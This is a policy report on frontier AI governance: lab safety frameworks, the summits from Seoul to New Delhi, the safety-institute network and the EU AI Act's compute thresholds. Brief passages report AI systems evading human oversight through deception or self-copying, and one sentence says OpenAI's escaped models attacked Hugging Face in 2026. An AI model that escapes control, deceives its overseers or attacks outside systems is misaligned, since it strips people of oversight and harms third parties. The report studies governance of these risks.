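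Several of those six have since backed away from it. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally, in some cases by making a pause depend on what competitors do. It traces Anthropic's change to version 3.0 of the company's framework. METR's *Published company policies* dates that version to February 2026 and lists four later versions, compared with four in the previous two and a half years.

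The companies have an argument that the world may be no safer if a careful developer stops and a careless one carries on. Anthropic and OpenAI now say they support the option of a pause, but only if well-resourced rivals in several countries, including China, stop at the same time on terms that everyone can verify. This position is coherent, but it is not what they signed. The Seoul text allows a company to revise its approach, but it makes no exception for a company whose rivals press ahead, and such an exception would have left the promise worth very little.

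The institute's panel of seven experts also graded the frameworks. Anthropic received a B-, OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C, Meta a C- and xAI a D. Zhipu had no published framework but still received a D-, largely because of Chinese regulation. Mistral received an F.

A company's practice can be better than its written framework. Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from general release in 2026 because the model could find and exploit software flaws, and publicly released a successor with safeguards in June. But *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) points out that outsiders rarely know whether a company is following its framework, and proposes that independent reviewers check. Anthropic and G42 had already promised to commission such reviews. California's law SB 53 goes further by requiring large developers to publish a framework and allowing fines of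 up to $1 million each time they violate it. Stelling and colleagues note that it is still unclear what counts as a violation, and vague thresholds are unlikely to make it clearer.

### The dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro

The best-known accusation of a broken promise concerns Google. On 25 March 2025 the company released Gemini 2.5 Pro without any report on safety testing. Google said the closed model beat its rivals by "meaningful margins", and within days offered it to all its free users. On 3 April Tulsee Doshi, who led the Gemini product, said that the release was "experimental", that Google had already run safety tests and that a report would follow with the full launch.

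A Google spokesperson told Fortune (2025) on 9 April that the model had been tested before release. PauseAI's *Google’s violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments* reports that Google did not answer direct questions about whether AISI had taken part. Google published a short model card, the document in which developers describe a model and its tests, 22 days after the release. A 17-page version on 28 April reported "significant" but not yet dangerous improvements in areas such as hacking. It mentioned outside testers without naming them.

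On 29 August, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google DeepMind of "a troubling breach of trust with governments and the public" in an open letter organised by PauseAI UK, which campaigns to halt the development of the most powerful AI. The signatories, who later numbered 63, included the former defence secretary Des Browne and members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. PauseAI UK's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025) asked the company to treat any publicly accessible model as deployed, to publish a timetable for future safety reports, and to name each model's outside testers and the dates of their tests.

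Google DeepMind said that it was fulfilling its public commitments, including those from Seoul, and that its models went through rigorous checks by AISI and others (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*). It gave TIME the names of three other testers, Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis, and confirmed that AISI had received the model only after its release.

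The parliamentarians had a weak case on timing. The companies had promised to assess a model before deploying it, and Google says it did. They had promised to consider outside evaluations only "as appropriate", and the commitments set no deadline for a report. PauseAI itself claims only that Google violated the "spirit" of this commitment. The parliamentarians' case is stronger on commitment VIII, under which companies explain how outsiders are involved. Google declined to do so when journalists asked, and named the outsiders five months after the release, in reply to an open letter. It could still argue that the commitment does not require an explanation for each model.

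Meta's model card for Llama 4, an open-weight model, was about as thin as Google's. xAI had published no safety report for Grok 4 more than a month after its release. OpenAI decided against a report for GPT-4.1, arguing that it was "not a frontier model" because OpenAI's own o3 and o4-mini did better on many benchmarks. That argument is defensible under the Seoul definition, but it also means that a company can remove a capable model from the scope of the commitments by releasing a better one.

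PauseAI UK's director, Joseph Miller, said the group had singled out Google because DeepMind has its headquarters in London. He concluded that voluntary commitments were "just not working" and called for regulation.

### The thresholds that governments promised

In the Ministerial Statement, the 27 countries said they planned to work with companies, academics and civil society to identify the point at which a frontier model's risks would be severe without safeguards, "with the ambition of developing proposals" before the Paris summit. The British government presented this as the first agreement between countries to develop shared risk thresholds. Michelle Donelan, then technology secretary, said companies would set the thresholds beyond which they would not release a model, while countries would "set thresholds where risks become severe".

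The ministers made a start by naming two dangerous abilities a model might have. One is to meaningfully help terrorists and other non-state groups acquire or use chemical or biological weapons. The other is to evade human oversight, for instance by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. To turn these into thresholds, the ministers would have had to agree how much help is meaningful and which test would measure it.

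Governments never adopted shared thresholds, either in Paris or a year later in New Delhi. The EU's AI Act has a numerical threshold, but it measures training compute and applies only in EU law. The governments' Seoul commitment was hard to break because it stated only an "ambition" to develop proposals "for consideration". The companies at least produced twelve documents that people can read and criticise, while the governments produced nothing comparable.

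In November 2026 Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway made a very similar promise, together with ten companies including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. They committed themselves to "establishing a common framework for the evaluation and risk management of frontier models", and they cite the Seoul commitments as groundwork in the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026). Only three of the six governments had signed the Ministerial Statement in 2024. Neither Britain nor the United States was among the first signatories of the new text, which remains open to others.

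### The network of safety institutes

The plan for a network of institutes fared better. The network began work in November 2024 with ten members: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US. Thirteen months later, after a meeting in San Diego, the members dropped "safety" from its name. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with the UK as coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

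The new name describes the work accurately. In February 2026 the members published eight points of agreement, set out in the AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. They agreed, for example, that evaluators should state their objectives, report their methods so that others can repeat the test, and allow for different languages and cultures. None of the eight points concerns how much risk is too much. The members also left open whether an evaluation needs a "risk model", meaning a theory of how the ability under test could lead to real harm. Without one, a government cannot tell from a test score whether a model has crossed a threshold.

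The network completed its first guidance document in July 2026, when it met in Seoul again. The document covers how to choose benchmarks for automated tests of language models, make results comparable and get the best performance from a model. The members plan to cover AI agents next, as the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) explains. Shared guidance is useful because two governments that measure the same model differently cannot agree on what they have found. Several other national institutes have also adopted Inspect, AISI's testing software, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri.

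The leaders in Seoul had hoped to go beyond common methods, and mentioned sharing information about particular models' risks and monitoring safety incidents together. Some of that now happens between pairs of countries. In October 2026 Britain and Canada renewed a partnership that includes sharing information on frontier risks and exploring coordinated evaluations and staff exchanges (Cabinet Office, *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership*, 2026).

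The United States, which has most of the leading developers, takes a narrower view of the network. NIST, the American standards agency, says in *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) that its AI centre takes part to promote innovation, "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence", and will continue to advocate for US interests. Membership did not protect Britain that autumn, when the White House's request to American developers interrupted AISI's early access to new models for 17 days, by Cavanaugh and Camilleri's count.

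## The Paris statement of 2025 and the New Delhi declaration of 2026

France and India co-chaired the next summit in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025. Governments had hoped to propose shared risk thresholds by then, but never did. Instead, the hosts asked participants to endorse a statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI, which the United States and Britain refused to do. A year later both countries signed the New Delhi summit's declaration, although it contains even less about the dangers of frontier AI than the Paris statement.

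### The Paris statement

The AI Action Summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) has six priorities:

- making AI more accessible, to reduce digital divides
- ensuring that AI is open, inclusive, transparent, ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy
- helping innovation to thrive while avoiding market concentration
- using AI in ways that benefit workers and labour markets
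- making AI sustainable for people and the planet
- strengthening international cooperation on governance

Nine countries, including France, Germany, India, Kenya and Nigeria, launched a platform to support public interest AI with data, computing power, audits and training. The signatories also welcomed an observatory on AI's energy use, a joint project with the International Energy Agency, and backed a network of observatories to study AI's effects on jobs. A footnote limits the statement to civil uses of AI.

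On safety, the signatories "commend" the Bletchley and Seoul summits and "note the voluntary commitments launched there". The word "risks" occurs once, in a promise to keep addressing the risks AI poses to "information integrity", roughly the reliability of what people read and watch. The text does not mention biological weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control.

Reports of how many countries signed the Paris statement range from 57 to 61. The French presidency's list from the day numbers 58 countries, but it includes Estonia twice, so the correct figure was 57. Fifteen organisations also signed, from the UN and the European Commission to Hugging Face. BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration* gives 60 countries, while CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit* gives 61 "countries and regional blocs". Late signatures probably explain most of the gap. Pineau, Kar-Gupta and MacAskill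 reported for Reuters that the French presidency said more countries might sign in the hours after the summit.

The Paris text was final well before the delegates arrived. On 6 February, the EU's member states unanimously approved endorsing it, according to the Council of the European Union's *End of Written Procedure* (2025). Transformer's *The embarrassing failure of the Paris AI Summit* describes the final statement as identical to a leaked draft dated 30 January. Any objections Washington and London raised in the last days did not change the wording.

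### Why Britain and the United States refused

The British government said it agreed with much of the statement but objected that the text lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not sufficiently address "harder questions around national security". Britain did sign separate agreements in Paris on sustainability and cybersecurity. In July, Twycross (2025), the minister for gambling and heritage, repeated these reasons for not signing the statement almost word for word to a member of the House of Lords.

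Many people suspected that Britain was following the United States. The Independent's *AI communique did not reflect UK’s stance on ‘opportunity and security’* (2025) mentions reports that the Americans had questioned the words "sustainable and inclusive". Downing Street denied any connection, saying "This isn't about the US." A week earlier, however, Herbie Bradley, a former employee of the AI Security Institute, had told Transformer's *Leaked* that signing would not be in the new US administration's interests, and that if the Americans stayed out, Britain should strongly consider doing the same.

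Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute told the BBC that it was hard to pinpoint what in the statement the government disagreed with. Andrew Dudfield of Full Fact, a fact-checking organisation, thought the refusal put Britain's credibility on AI safety at risk. UKAI, a trade body for AI businesses, cautiously welcomed the refusal, partly because it kept open the chance to work closely with American partners.

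Britain's description of the text was fair, since the statement is vague about governance and does not cover national security. But these weaknesses would normally be a reason to ask for a better text rather than to decline to sign a non-binding one that the government mostly agreed with.

The United States declined to set out its reasons, according to the Law Gazette. The best evidence is the speech that Vice-President JD Vance gave on 11 February. He said he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. Vance (2025), in *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris*, warned that "excessive regulation of the AI sector could kill a transformative industry". He gave several reasons:

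- Restricting AI now would unfairly benefit the companies that already lead the field.
- America owed its lead to an open regulatory environment. Of the roughly $700 billion that he expected the world to spend on AI in 2028, over half would probably go to the United States.
- Smaller firms suffer most from heavy rules. Under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, they face endless legal costs or the risk of massive fines, and some companies simply block European users.

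Vance also warned foreign governments against "tightening the screws" on American technology companies, which he said America "cannot and will not accept". He did not reject international rules altogether, but wanted them to foster AI rather than strangle it, and invited other countries to follow the American model. The transcript *JD Vance’s full speech on AI and the EU* includes his best-known line, that the AI future would not be won "by hand-wringing about safety".

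The argument about small firms is reasonable against the GDPR, which applies to almost any business that handles personal data, but much weaker against rules for frontier models. Very few companies can afford to train a frontier model, so a duty that applies only to them falls on the incumbents and does not affect the start-ups and graduate students Vance wanted to protect.

His speech also does not show what in the Paris statement the United States could not accept, because the statement contained no regulation. The most likely obstacles are its language on diversity, inclusion and sustainability, which Transformer had flagged as a problem before the summit, and its support for a UN dialogue on AI governance.

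French President Emmanuel Macron defended regulation at the summit, saying, "We need these rules for AI to move forward." But he also wanted to attract companies to France, which gave the hosts a reason to keep the mood optimistic. According to CSIS, France secured investment commitments of more than €109 billion.

### The complaint about severe risks, and the French reply

Safety researchers and campaigners, by contrast, criticised the statement for doing too little about AI risk. Stuart Russell, a leading computer scientist, called its failure to address catastrophic risks "negligence of an unprecedented magnitude". Andrea Miotti of the campaign group ControlAI found it "wholly devoid of any action to address AI risk". According to Axios' *"Don't miss out" replaces "doom is nigh" at Paris' AI summit* (2025), Yoshua Bengio, whose *International AI Safety Report* had come out shortly before,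 said that, given the science, world leaders needed to take major risks much more seriously and that the summit had missed the chance. Anthropic thanked the French government for its efforts but asked for "greater focus and urgency" and wanted the risks of AI to be a central feature of the next summit.

The Paris summit's programme, like its statement, devoted little space to safety. *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, reports that participants hastily organised their own sessions on security threats and company safety frameworks in hotels around Paris. Bengio's report was discussed in a back room.

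Anne Bouverot, who led the summit for France, had answered this complaint before the summit opened. Asked about AI systems escaping human control, she said there was no evidence of that risk today. She thought Bletchley had taken place in something of a "science fiction" mood, at the height of the excitement over ChatGPT, and that the debate had since moved on. Transformer replied that there was growing experimental evidence of models deceiving people and pursuing goals their developers did not intend.

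Bouverot's answer covers only loss of control, but the Bletchley signatories had worried at least as much about deliberate misuse. If the evidence was thin in early 2025, that was a reason to keep testing models, yet Bradley noted that the Paris draft had nothing concrete on government testing. Events in 2026 also weakened Bouverot's claim. OpenAI's escaped models attacked the website Hugging Face, one of the Paris statement's signatories, and in November France itself backed the joint declaration on evaluating frontier models.

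Some participants were more satisfied. Rebecca Finlay, head of Partnership on AI, a non-profit that signed the statement, told Axios that the right conversations were happening because the right people were there, even if the official results showed no tangible progress.

### The seven pillars of New Delhi

India held the fourth summit from 16 to 21 February 2026. It was the first in the Global South, as Nolan (2026), in *India’s AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*, pointed out. The organisers named it the AI Impact Summit and built the declaration around seven pillars, or "chakras". Each has at least one initiative attached to it in the AI Impact Summit (2026) text:

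| Pillar | Initiative | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Democratising AI resources | Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI | Wider access to basic AI resources, and support for local innovation |
| Economic growth and social good | Global AI Impact Commons | Helping countries copy and scale up successful uses of AI |
| Secure and trusted AI | Trusted AI Commons, with a guidance note | A shared collection of tools, benchmarks and good practice |
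| Science | International Network of AI for Science Institutions | Connecting scientists and pooling research capacity |
| Access for social empowerment | A platform with no name as yet | Exchanging knowledge about AI that widens access to services and opportunities |
| Human capital | Guiding principles for reskilling, and a playbook on workforce development | Preparing workers and officials for an economy that uses AI |
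| Resilience, innovation and efficiency | Guiding principles, and a playbook on resilient infrastructure | AI systems that use less energy and cost less |

The signatories mostly "take note of" or "recognize" these initiatives. They do not promise to join or fund any of them, and the text has no budget or deadlines.

The pillar on secure and trusted AI comes closest to the subject of Bletchley. The signatories say there that "deepening our understanding of the potential security aspects remains important", and they recognise the importance of "industry-led voluntary measures", technical solutions and "appropriate policy frameworks that enable innovation". They name no dangers, and the words "risk" and "safety" do not appear in the declaration. The Trusted AI Commons could still be useful, because a country without its own testing institute could use its benchmarks. According to the Global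 Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit* (2026), companies made separate voluntary promises in New Delhi, called the Frontier AI Impact Commitments.

### How many countries endorsed it

Eighty-nine countries, including the US and the UK, and two international organisations endorsed the New Delhi declaration, making 91 endorsements in the final count. The organisations are the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency. The lower totals in the press are consistent with this count. Business Today's *86 countries back India AI Impact Summit declaration* (2026) reported 86 countries and two organisations on 21 February, which other reports combined as 88. India's technology ministry announced on 24 February that Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala had also joined, according to IANS's *91 countries and global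 organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026).

China, Russia, Iran, Israel and Ukraine are all on the list. Fifty of the 57 countries on the first Paris list also endorsed the New Delhi declaration. Nigeria, South Africa and Thailand were among the seven that did not, which is a little surprising because the organisers presented the New Delhi summit as the Global South's own.

### The draft of 10 February

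The Council of the European Union's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026) is a draft marked "revised" that officials in Brussels circulated to the EU's member states nine days before the date on the final declaration. It differs from the final text only in small details. The final version corrects "in complimentarily with" to "in complementarity with" and "work to fostering" to "work to foster", changes "centered" to the British "centred" and adds a comma. It also omits the number of participating countries, which the draft had left blank, and adds the words "international organizations" to the heading above the list of endorsers.

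No commitment became stronger or weaker in those nine days. Any bargaining over the substance, by the United States or anyone else, had finished by 10 February. The ministers and heads of government who came to New Delhi endorsed a finished text, much as in Paris.

### Why Washington could sign

The New Delhi declaration makes no demands on the United States. It uses the word "voluntary" ten times, and its signatories promise to respect national sovereignty and laws. The phrase "industry-led voluntary measures" would fit in an American government paper.

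The New Delhi declaration also leaves out most of what probably bothered the Americans in Paris. The Paris statement referred to human rights, gender equality, market concentration and the UN's plans for AI governance. The New Delhi text mentions none of these, and it doesn't use the words "inclusive" or "sustainable". Its passage on energy is about efficiency and affordability, which an administration hostile to climate policy can support as a way of cutting costs.

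The United States also stood to gain from the New Delhi declaration, which encourages 89 countries to adopt AI faster, because most of the leading companies that sell AI are American. Vance had said in Paris that he wanted America to be "the partner of choice" for countries expanding their use of AI. The US could promote AI adoption abroad while still opposing global governance, which Michael Kratsios attacked at the New Delhi summit.

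Britain's signature is harder to explain. Britain refused the Paris statement for saying too little about global governance and national security, and the New Delhi declaration says less about both, so by that standard Britain had more reason to refuse in 2026. The simplest explanation is that signing in 2026 no longer put it at odds with the United States, although the British government has always denied that it refused the Paris statement to side with the United States.

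### From safety to access and adoption

Some commentators were glad that severe risks received less attention. Tech Policy Press argued that speculative dangers had always distracted people from AI's real and urgent harms, and that Britain should have signed the Paris statement to help shift attention away from those dangers. The Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI's *The Paris AI Summit* regretted the two refusals to sign but welcomed a text about sustainability, human rights and the future of work instead of existential threats.

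One argument for discussing more than catastrophic risk at the summits is that most of the countries that signed in New Delhi have no frontier developer to regulate. The government of Bhutan or Fiji can do very little about the safety of OpenAI's next model, but it can train its officials, buy computing power and learn from what has worked elsewhere. If the summits discussed only catastrophic risk, these countries would have little reason to attend, and an agreement on severe risks may eventually need their support.

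The summits also did little about present harms, which weakens the argument based on them. eTrade for all credits the Paris statement with giving more weight to short-term risks, such as risks to jobs and consumers. But Transformer points out that on jobs and energy the signatories only set up observatories, and RUSI found discussion of current harms in Paris "notably muted". The New Delhi declaration dropped consumer protection and replaced the concern about jobs with guidance on retraining. The summits had moved from discussing harms to discussing opportunities, which critics of Bletchley, such as the signatories of the 2023 open letter, had not asked for.

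Nick Moës of The Future Society, an AI governance non-profit, took a position between the two camps. He called the energy observatory an important step forward and the public interest platform promising, but wanted stronger international efforts against both systemic risks and harms to particular groups. A summit can do all of this, since the access agenda does not conflict with safety testing and Bletchley's signatories had already said they wanted to bring in more countries. After Seoul, the series mainly lost the time and attention of senior politicians, which are hard to replace because no other regular meeting had brought the American and Chinese governments together on frontier risk.

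### The four summits compared

| Summit | Severe risks | Duties on developers | Open models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, 2023 | "Serious, even catastrophic, harm", with most concern about cybersecurity and biotechnology | A "particularly strong responsibility" for safety, including testing | No mention |
| Seoul, 2024 | Ministers name help with chemical or biological weapons, and evasion of human oversight | No new legal duties, but companies promise to set thresholds and to stop if they cannot stay below them | Companies mention weights only in connection with theft |
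| Paris, 2025 | None | None, though signatories "note" the earlier voluntary commitments | Support for solutions "focusing on open AI models", within each country's rules |
| New Delhi, 2026 | None, only "potential security aspects" | None, though signatories recognise "industry-led voluntary measures" | Support for "open-source AI applications", where appropriate |

Governments did not place a binding duty on developers at any of the four summits. The closest equivalent is the promise companies made in Seoul not to develop or deploy a model if they could not sufficiently reduce its risks. Governments have since neither strengthened that promise nor checked whether companies keep it.

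The summit texts began to mention open models when they stopped mentioning severe risks. This makes political sense, because an open-weight model is the cheapest way for a country without its own developers to build on advanced AI, and France and China are home to some of the most important companies that release such models. In Paris the president of the European Commission, Ursula von der Leyen, also promised to "embrace the power of open source". But the signatories praised openness without weighing it against the difficulty of recalling a dangerous model. The governments at Bletchley and Seoul had worried about dangerous models, but their texts did not mention openness.

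The two texts that favour openness also differ in what they cover, since the Paris wording is about models and the New Delhi wording is about applications. An open-source application can still rely on a closed model that its developer rents from OpenAI or Google, so the New Delhi text posed no threat to American developers of closed models.

Summit texts with more signatories have tended to contain less. The Seoul ministers' statement, which named dangerous abilities, had the support of 27 countries, compared with about 60 for the Paris statement and 89 for the New Delhi declaration. China signed the Bletchley, Paris and New Delhi texts but none of the governments' texts from Seoul, which were the most specific of the series. A host who wants a detailed agreement on severe risks will probably have to accept fewer signatories, or at least fewer at first.

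### Geneva, June 2027

Switzerland will host the fifth summit at the Palexpo exhibition centre in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027. The Swiss president, Guy Parmelin, announced in New Delhi that the country was ready to host it. Swissinfo reports that the United Arab Emirates will host the next summit in 2028.

The theme of the 2027 Geneva summit is "Bridging Innovation and Trust". *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026), from BAKOM, the Swiss communications office, gives two priorities: AI as a driver of prosperity for all, and its "trustworthy, responsible and safe use". The word "safe" returns here, but it applies to use, which is a narrower subject than the development of frontier models. Governments, businesses, researchers and civil society will be able to contribute beforehand through a series of events called the Road to Geneva.

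The Swiss government has put Fabiola Gianotti in charge of overall coordination. She is a physicist who led CERN, the particle physics laboratory outside Geneva, from 2016 to 2025, and has experience getting many governments to pay for and run a project together. The main event will cost about 6 million Swiss francs. Sponsors may contribute but will have no influence over the agenda or the political results, according to the Swiss Federal Council's *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026).

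The Federal Council wants "partnerships, initiatives and joint approaches" that last beyond the summit, which leaves open whether there will be another declaration and whether it will address severe risks. In July 2026 the minister responsible, Albert Rösti, gave some idea of Swiss thinking at the first UN dialogue on AI governance, also in Geneva. La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026) reports that he wants to include developing countries and connect rule-making more closely with science and practical uses. The threats he named were arbitrary surveillance, disinformation and the weakening of institutions.

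*Der Genfer KI-Gipfel muss Resultate bringen* (Andrey, 2026), a column by a member of the Swiss parliament, argues that AI systems are growing more powerful within weeks and months and that the Geneva summit must produce more than a nice group photo. The summit falls five months before the G20 meeting in Manchester, where Britain hopes to agree global AI rules, so governments could use Geneva to find out how much the United States and China would accept.

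## The EU AI Act's rules for the most capable models

The EU placed binding duties on developers in the AI Act, which none of the four summits did. Whether it would do so was in doubt until late in the negotiations. In November 2023, less than three weeks after the Bletchley summit, France, Germany and Italy jointly proposed that developers of general-purpose models regulate themselves.

### The dispute of late 2023

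The Commission's first draft of the Act, from 2021, sorted uses of AI by risk. The Council and the Parliament later added the chapter on general-purpose models, according to the European Parliament's research service. Sorting by use did not suit these models, because the same model can write a poem or screen job applicants, and its developer cannot know in advance what each customer will do with it. The release of ChatGPT in late 2022 made the problem obvious. In June 2023 the Parliament adopted a position that put binding duties on the developers of all "foundation models", the usual term at the time, including a duty to identify and reduce foreseeable risks.

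The three governments instead backed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct", according to Inquirer Technology's *Germany, France, Italy reach pact on future AI regulation* (2023). The Decoder's *France, Germany and Italy join forces to propose unified AI regulation* explains that companies could choose whether to sign a code, which would then bind those that did, with no sanctions at first. Euractiv (2023), which also saw the governments' paper, reported that they wanted such codes in place of prescriptive obligations. According to The Decoder, the governments objected to an earlier idea of binding only the major providers, most of them American, saying that this could reduce trust in smaller European ones.

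France and Germany also had companies to protect. France's Mistral and Germany's Aleph Alpha were building such models and pressed for lighter rules. Volker Wissing, Germany's digital minister, argued that the EU should regulate the applications of AI and not the technology. That approach works for a hiring tool, which its seller can test for bias, but much less well for a chatbot that helps someone make a weapon, because the model's developer is often the only company that can prevent this. On 28 November a group of AI experts warned the German government that people would regard an Act that left out foundation models as a historic failure.

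On 8 December 2023, after three days of talks, negotiators agreed to divide general-purpose models into two tiers. Every provider has to document its model, but only providers of models with systemic risk have to assess and reduce those risks. These duties are binding, as the Parliament had wanted, though the heavier ones cover far fewer companies than it had proposed in June. The deal also included the codes that France, Germany and Italy had asked for, but a company that refuses to sign still has to obey the law. Mistral and Aleph Alpha both signed the resulting code.

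### Which models count as general-purpose

The Act defines a general-purpose model by its "significant generality" and gives no number, so developers could not be sure whether the definition covered their models. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) supply one. A model probably counts if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate text, speech, or images or video from a written prompt. Developers use roughly that much compute to train a model with a billion weights on a large amount of data. The threshold for systemic risk is 100 times as high.

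The test is only a first indication that a model is general-purpose. The European Commission's (2025) guidelines give the example of a speech-to-text model trained with 10^24 operations, which passes both parts of the test but is not general-purpose because it can do only one thing well. A weather model or chess program trained with as many operations fails the test because it does not generate language or pictures. A model trained with fewer than 10^23 operations can still count as general-purpose if it is unusually versatile. The Commission will base its enforcement on the guidelines, although they do not bind providers and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative reading of the Act.

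A company becomes a provider when it first supplies its model in the EU in the course of business, even free of charge. It can do this through a download, a cloud service, a phone app or a chatbot on a website. The Commission also includes models that never leave the company if the company uses them in processes that are essential to a product or service for others, or that affect people's rights in the EU. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, warns companies not to assume that a model they keep in-house is out of scope. The Commission's reading could matter a great deal for frontier developers, which may use a new model internally for months before releasing it.

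Developers outside Europe cannot avoid the Act just by selling through another company. If an American company licenses a model to a Canadian one, and the Canadian company builds it into a product for the EU, the American company is normally the provider. The Canadian company takes on the provider's duties only if the American company has clearly ruled out the use of its model in the EU. Companies that fine-tune someone else's model rarely become providers. Under the European Commission's *General FAQ*, they do so only if the fine-tuning uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original model.

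### What every provider must do

Article 53 gives the provider of any general-purpose model four duties:

- It keeps technical documentation on the model, including how it trained and tested it, and hands this to the AI Office or national authorities on request.
- It gives companies that build on the model enough information to understand what the model can and cannot do, and to meet their own duties under the Act.
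- It adopts a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and in particular for finding and respecting the opt-outs of rights holders who do not want their work used for training.
- It publishes a sufficiently detailed summary of the training content, on a template from the AI Office.

The technical documentation covers the model's architecture, its training data, and the computing power and energy used to train it. Providers of open-source models are exempt from the first two duties unless their model carries systemic risk. Under Article 54, a provider from outside the EU must also appoint a representative in the EU whom the authorities can contact.

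These duties mostly involve paperwork, and none limits what a model may be able to do. A small developer can therefore meet the lower tier's demands without testing for dangerous capabilities, as the three governments wanted for firms like Mistral in 2023. The provider must publish only one of the four documents, the training summary.

### How a model is classed as carrying systemic risk

The Act defines systemic risk as a risk specific to the most capable general-purpose models. The risk must be able to spread at scale and must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of their effects on health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society. Under Article 51, a model can be classified as having systemic risk in two ways.

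A model can come under these rules in two ways. The first is by having "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines as capabilities that "match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models". Like the Bletchley Declaration's definition of frontier AI, this standard changes as models advance, but the Act also presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The second is by being designated by the Commission, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists.

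Article 52 requires a provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will. Providers usually learn this before they meet the threshold. They book computing power before a large training run starts, so the Commission expects them to estimate the total beforehand and, if it is above the threshold, to notify it then. The AI Office can therefore learn of a frontier model months before its release, whereas the summit texts gave governments no right to such notice.

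The provider may argue in its notification that the model does not belong in the class, and must supply evidence, such as benchmark results showing that the model is well behind the leading models. The Commission will not accept the argument that filters or other safeguards have made a dangerous model safe, since the underlying risk remains and must still be managed. The duties apply while the Commission decides. If it agrees with the provider, the duties end when it informs the provider, though the provider must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially.

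The Commission must also publish an up-to-date list of models with systemic risk, subject to trade secrets.

### Working out a model's training compute

For a standard language model, the guidelines give the usual rule of thumb for training compute as C ≈ 6 × P × D, where P is the number of weights and D is the number of training tokens. The six is the approximate number of operations the computer does for each weight and each token. About two of these, a multiplication and an addition, go into making a prediction, and about four go into working out how to adjust the weight.

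Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, released in July 2024, on 15.6 trillion tokens. The model has 405 billion weights, so training took 6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13), or about 3.8 × 10^25 operations. The figure for DeepSeek-V3, released five months later, is less than a tenth of that. Zhipu's GLM-5, from February 2026, is also below the threshold.

| Model | Weights used per token | Training tokens | Estimated compute (FLOP) | Share of the 10^25 threshold |
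|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10^25 | 380% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 | 33% |
| GLM-5 | 40 billion | 28.5 trillion | 6.8 × 10^24 | 68% |

The Commission's formula uses the total number of weights for P, but it is meant for "dense" models such as Llama, which use all their weights for every token. DeepSeek-V3 is a "mixture of experts", which splits its 671 billion weights into groups and sends each token through only a few of them. Using all 671 billion in the formula would give about 6 × 10^25 operations and wrongly place the model far above the threshold. The legal test counts the operations that the computers actually performed, so P should be 37 billion, the number of weights used for each token.

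A provider can also estimate training compute from its hardware, by multiplying the number of chips by the seconds they ran, their peak speed and the average share of that speed they reached. In the guidelines' example, training an image generator took 200,000 chip-hours on chips with a peak speed of 300 trillion operations a second and an assumed utilisation of 50 per cent, which gives about 10^23 operations. The provider may use either method if it believes its estimate is accurate to within 30 per cent. That margin would not move any model in the table across the 10^25 threshold, but a model estimated at 9 × 10^24 could be above it.

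The estimates in the table leave out some compute that the law counts. The total for systemic risk is cumulative, so it includes fine-tuning after the main training run and the compute used to produce private training data. If a developer has a model write 100 practice answers and keeps the best ten, the developer has to count the compute for all 100. It does not have to count safety tests, failed experiments or the training of separate models that only score the answers.

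The count of a model's training compute can also leave out the training of a "parent" model. In distillation, a developer trains a smaller model to imitate a larger one, and the smaller model can gain much of the larger one's ability with a fraction of the compute. A company could in principle spend 10^26 operations on a parent, keep it in-house and sell only a small model that falls below the threshold. The Act might still cover the parent if the company uses it to provide a service, but that depends on the Commission's reading of the law, which no court has confirmed.

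### The case against counting compute

DeepSeek reported that V3 beat Llama 3.1 405B on most benchmarks. If that is right, the EU's test presumes systemic risk in Llama but not in V3, the stronger model. GLM-5 is a more worrying case because its successor, GLM-5.2, was only months behind closed frontier models in the AI Security Institute's cyber tests. Zhipu's later training may have pushed GLM-5.2 over the EU's threshold, but GLM-5 shows how close a developer can get to the frontier while staying under that threshold.

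The threshold also covers models that are no longer among the most capable. Llama 3.1 405B was among the best models in the world in mid-2024 and is now far behind, but it remains above the threshold because it took 3.8 × 10^25 operations to train. Meta could argue that the presumption no longer fits the model. Either way, the company has until August 2027 to comply because it released the model before August 2025.

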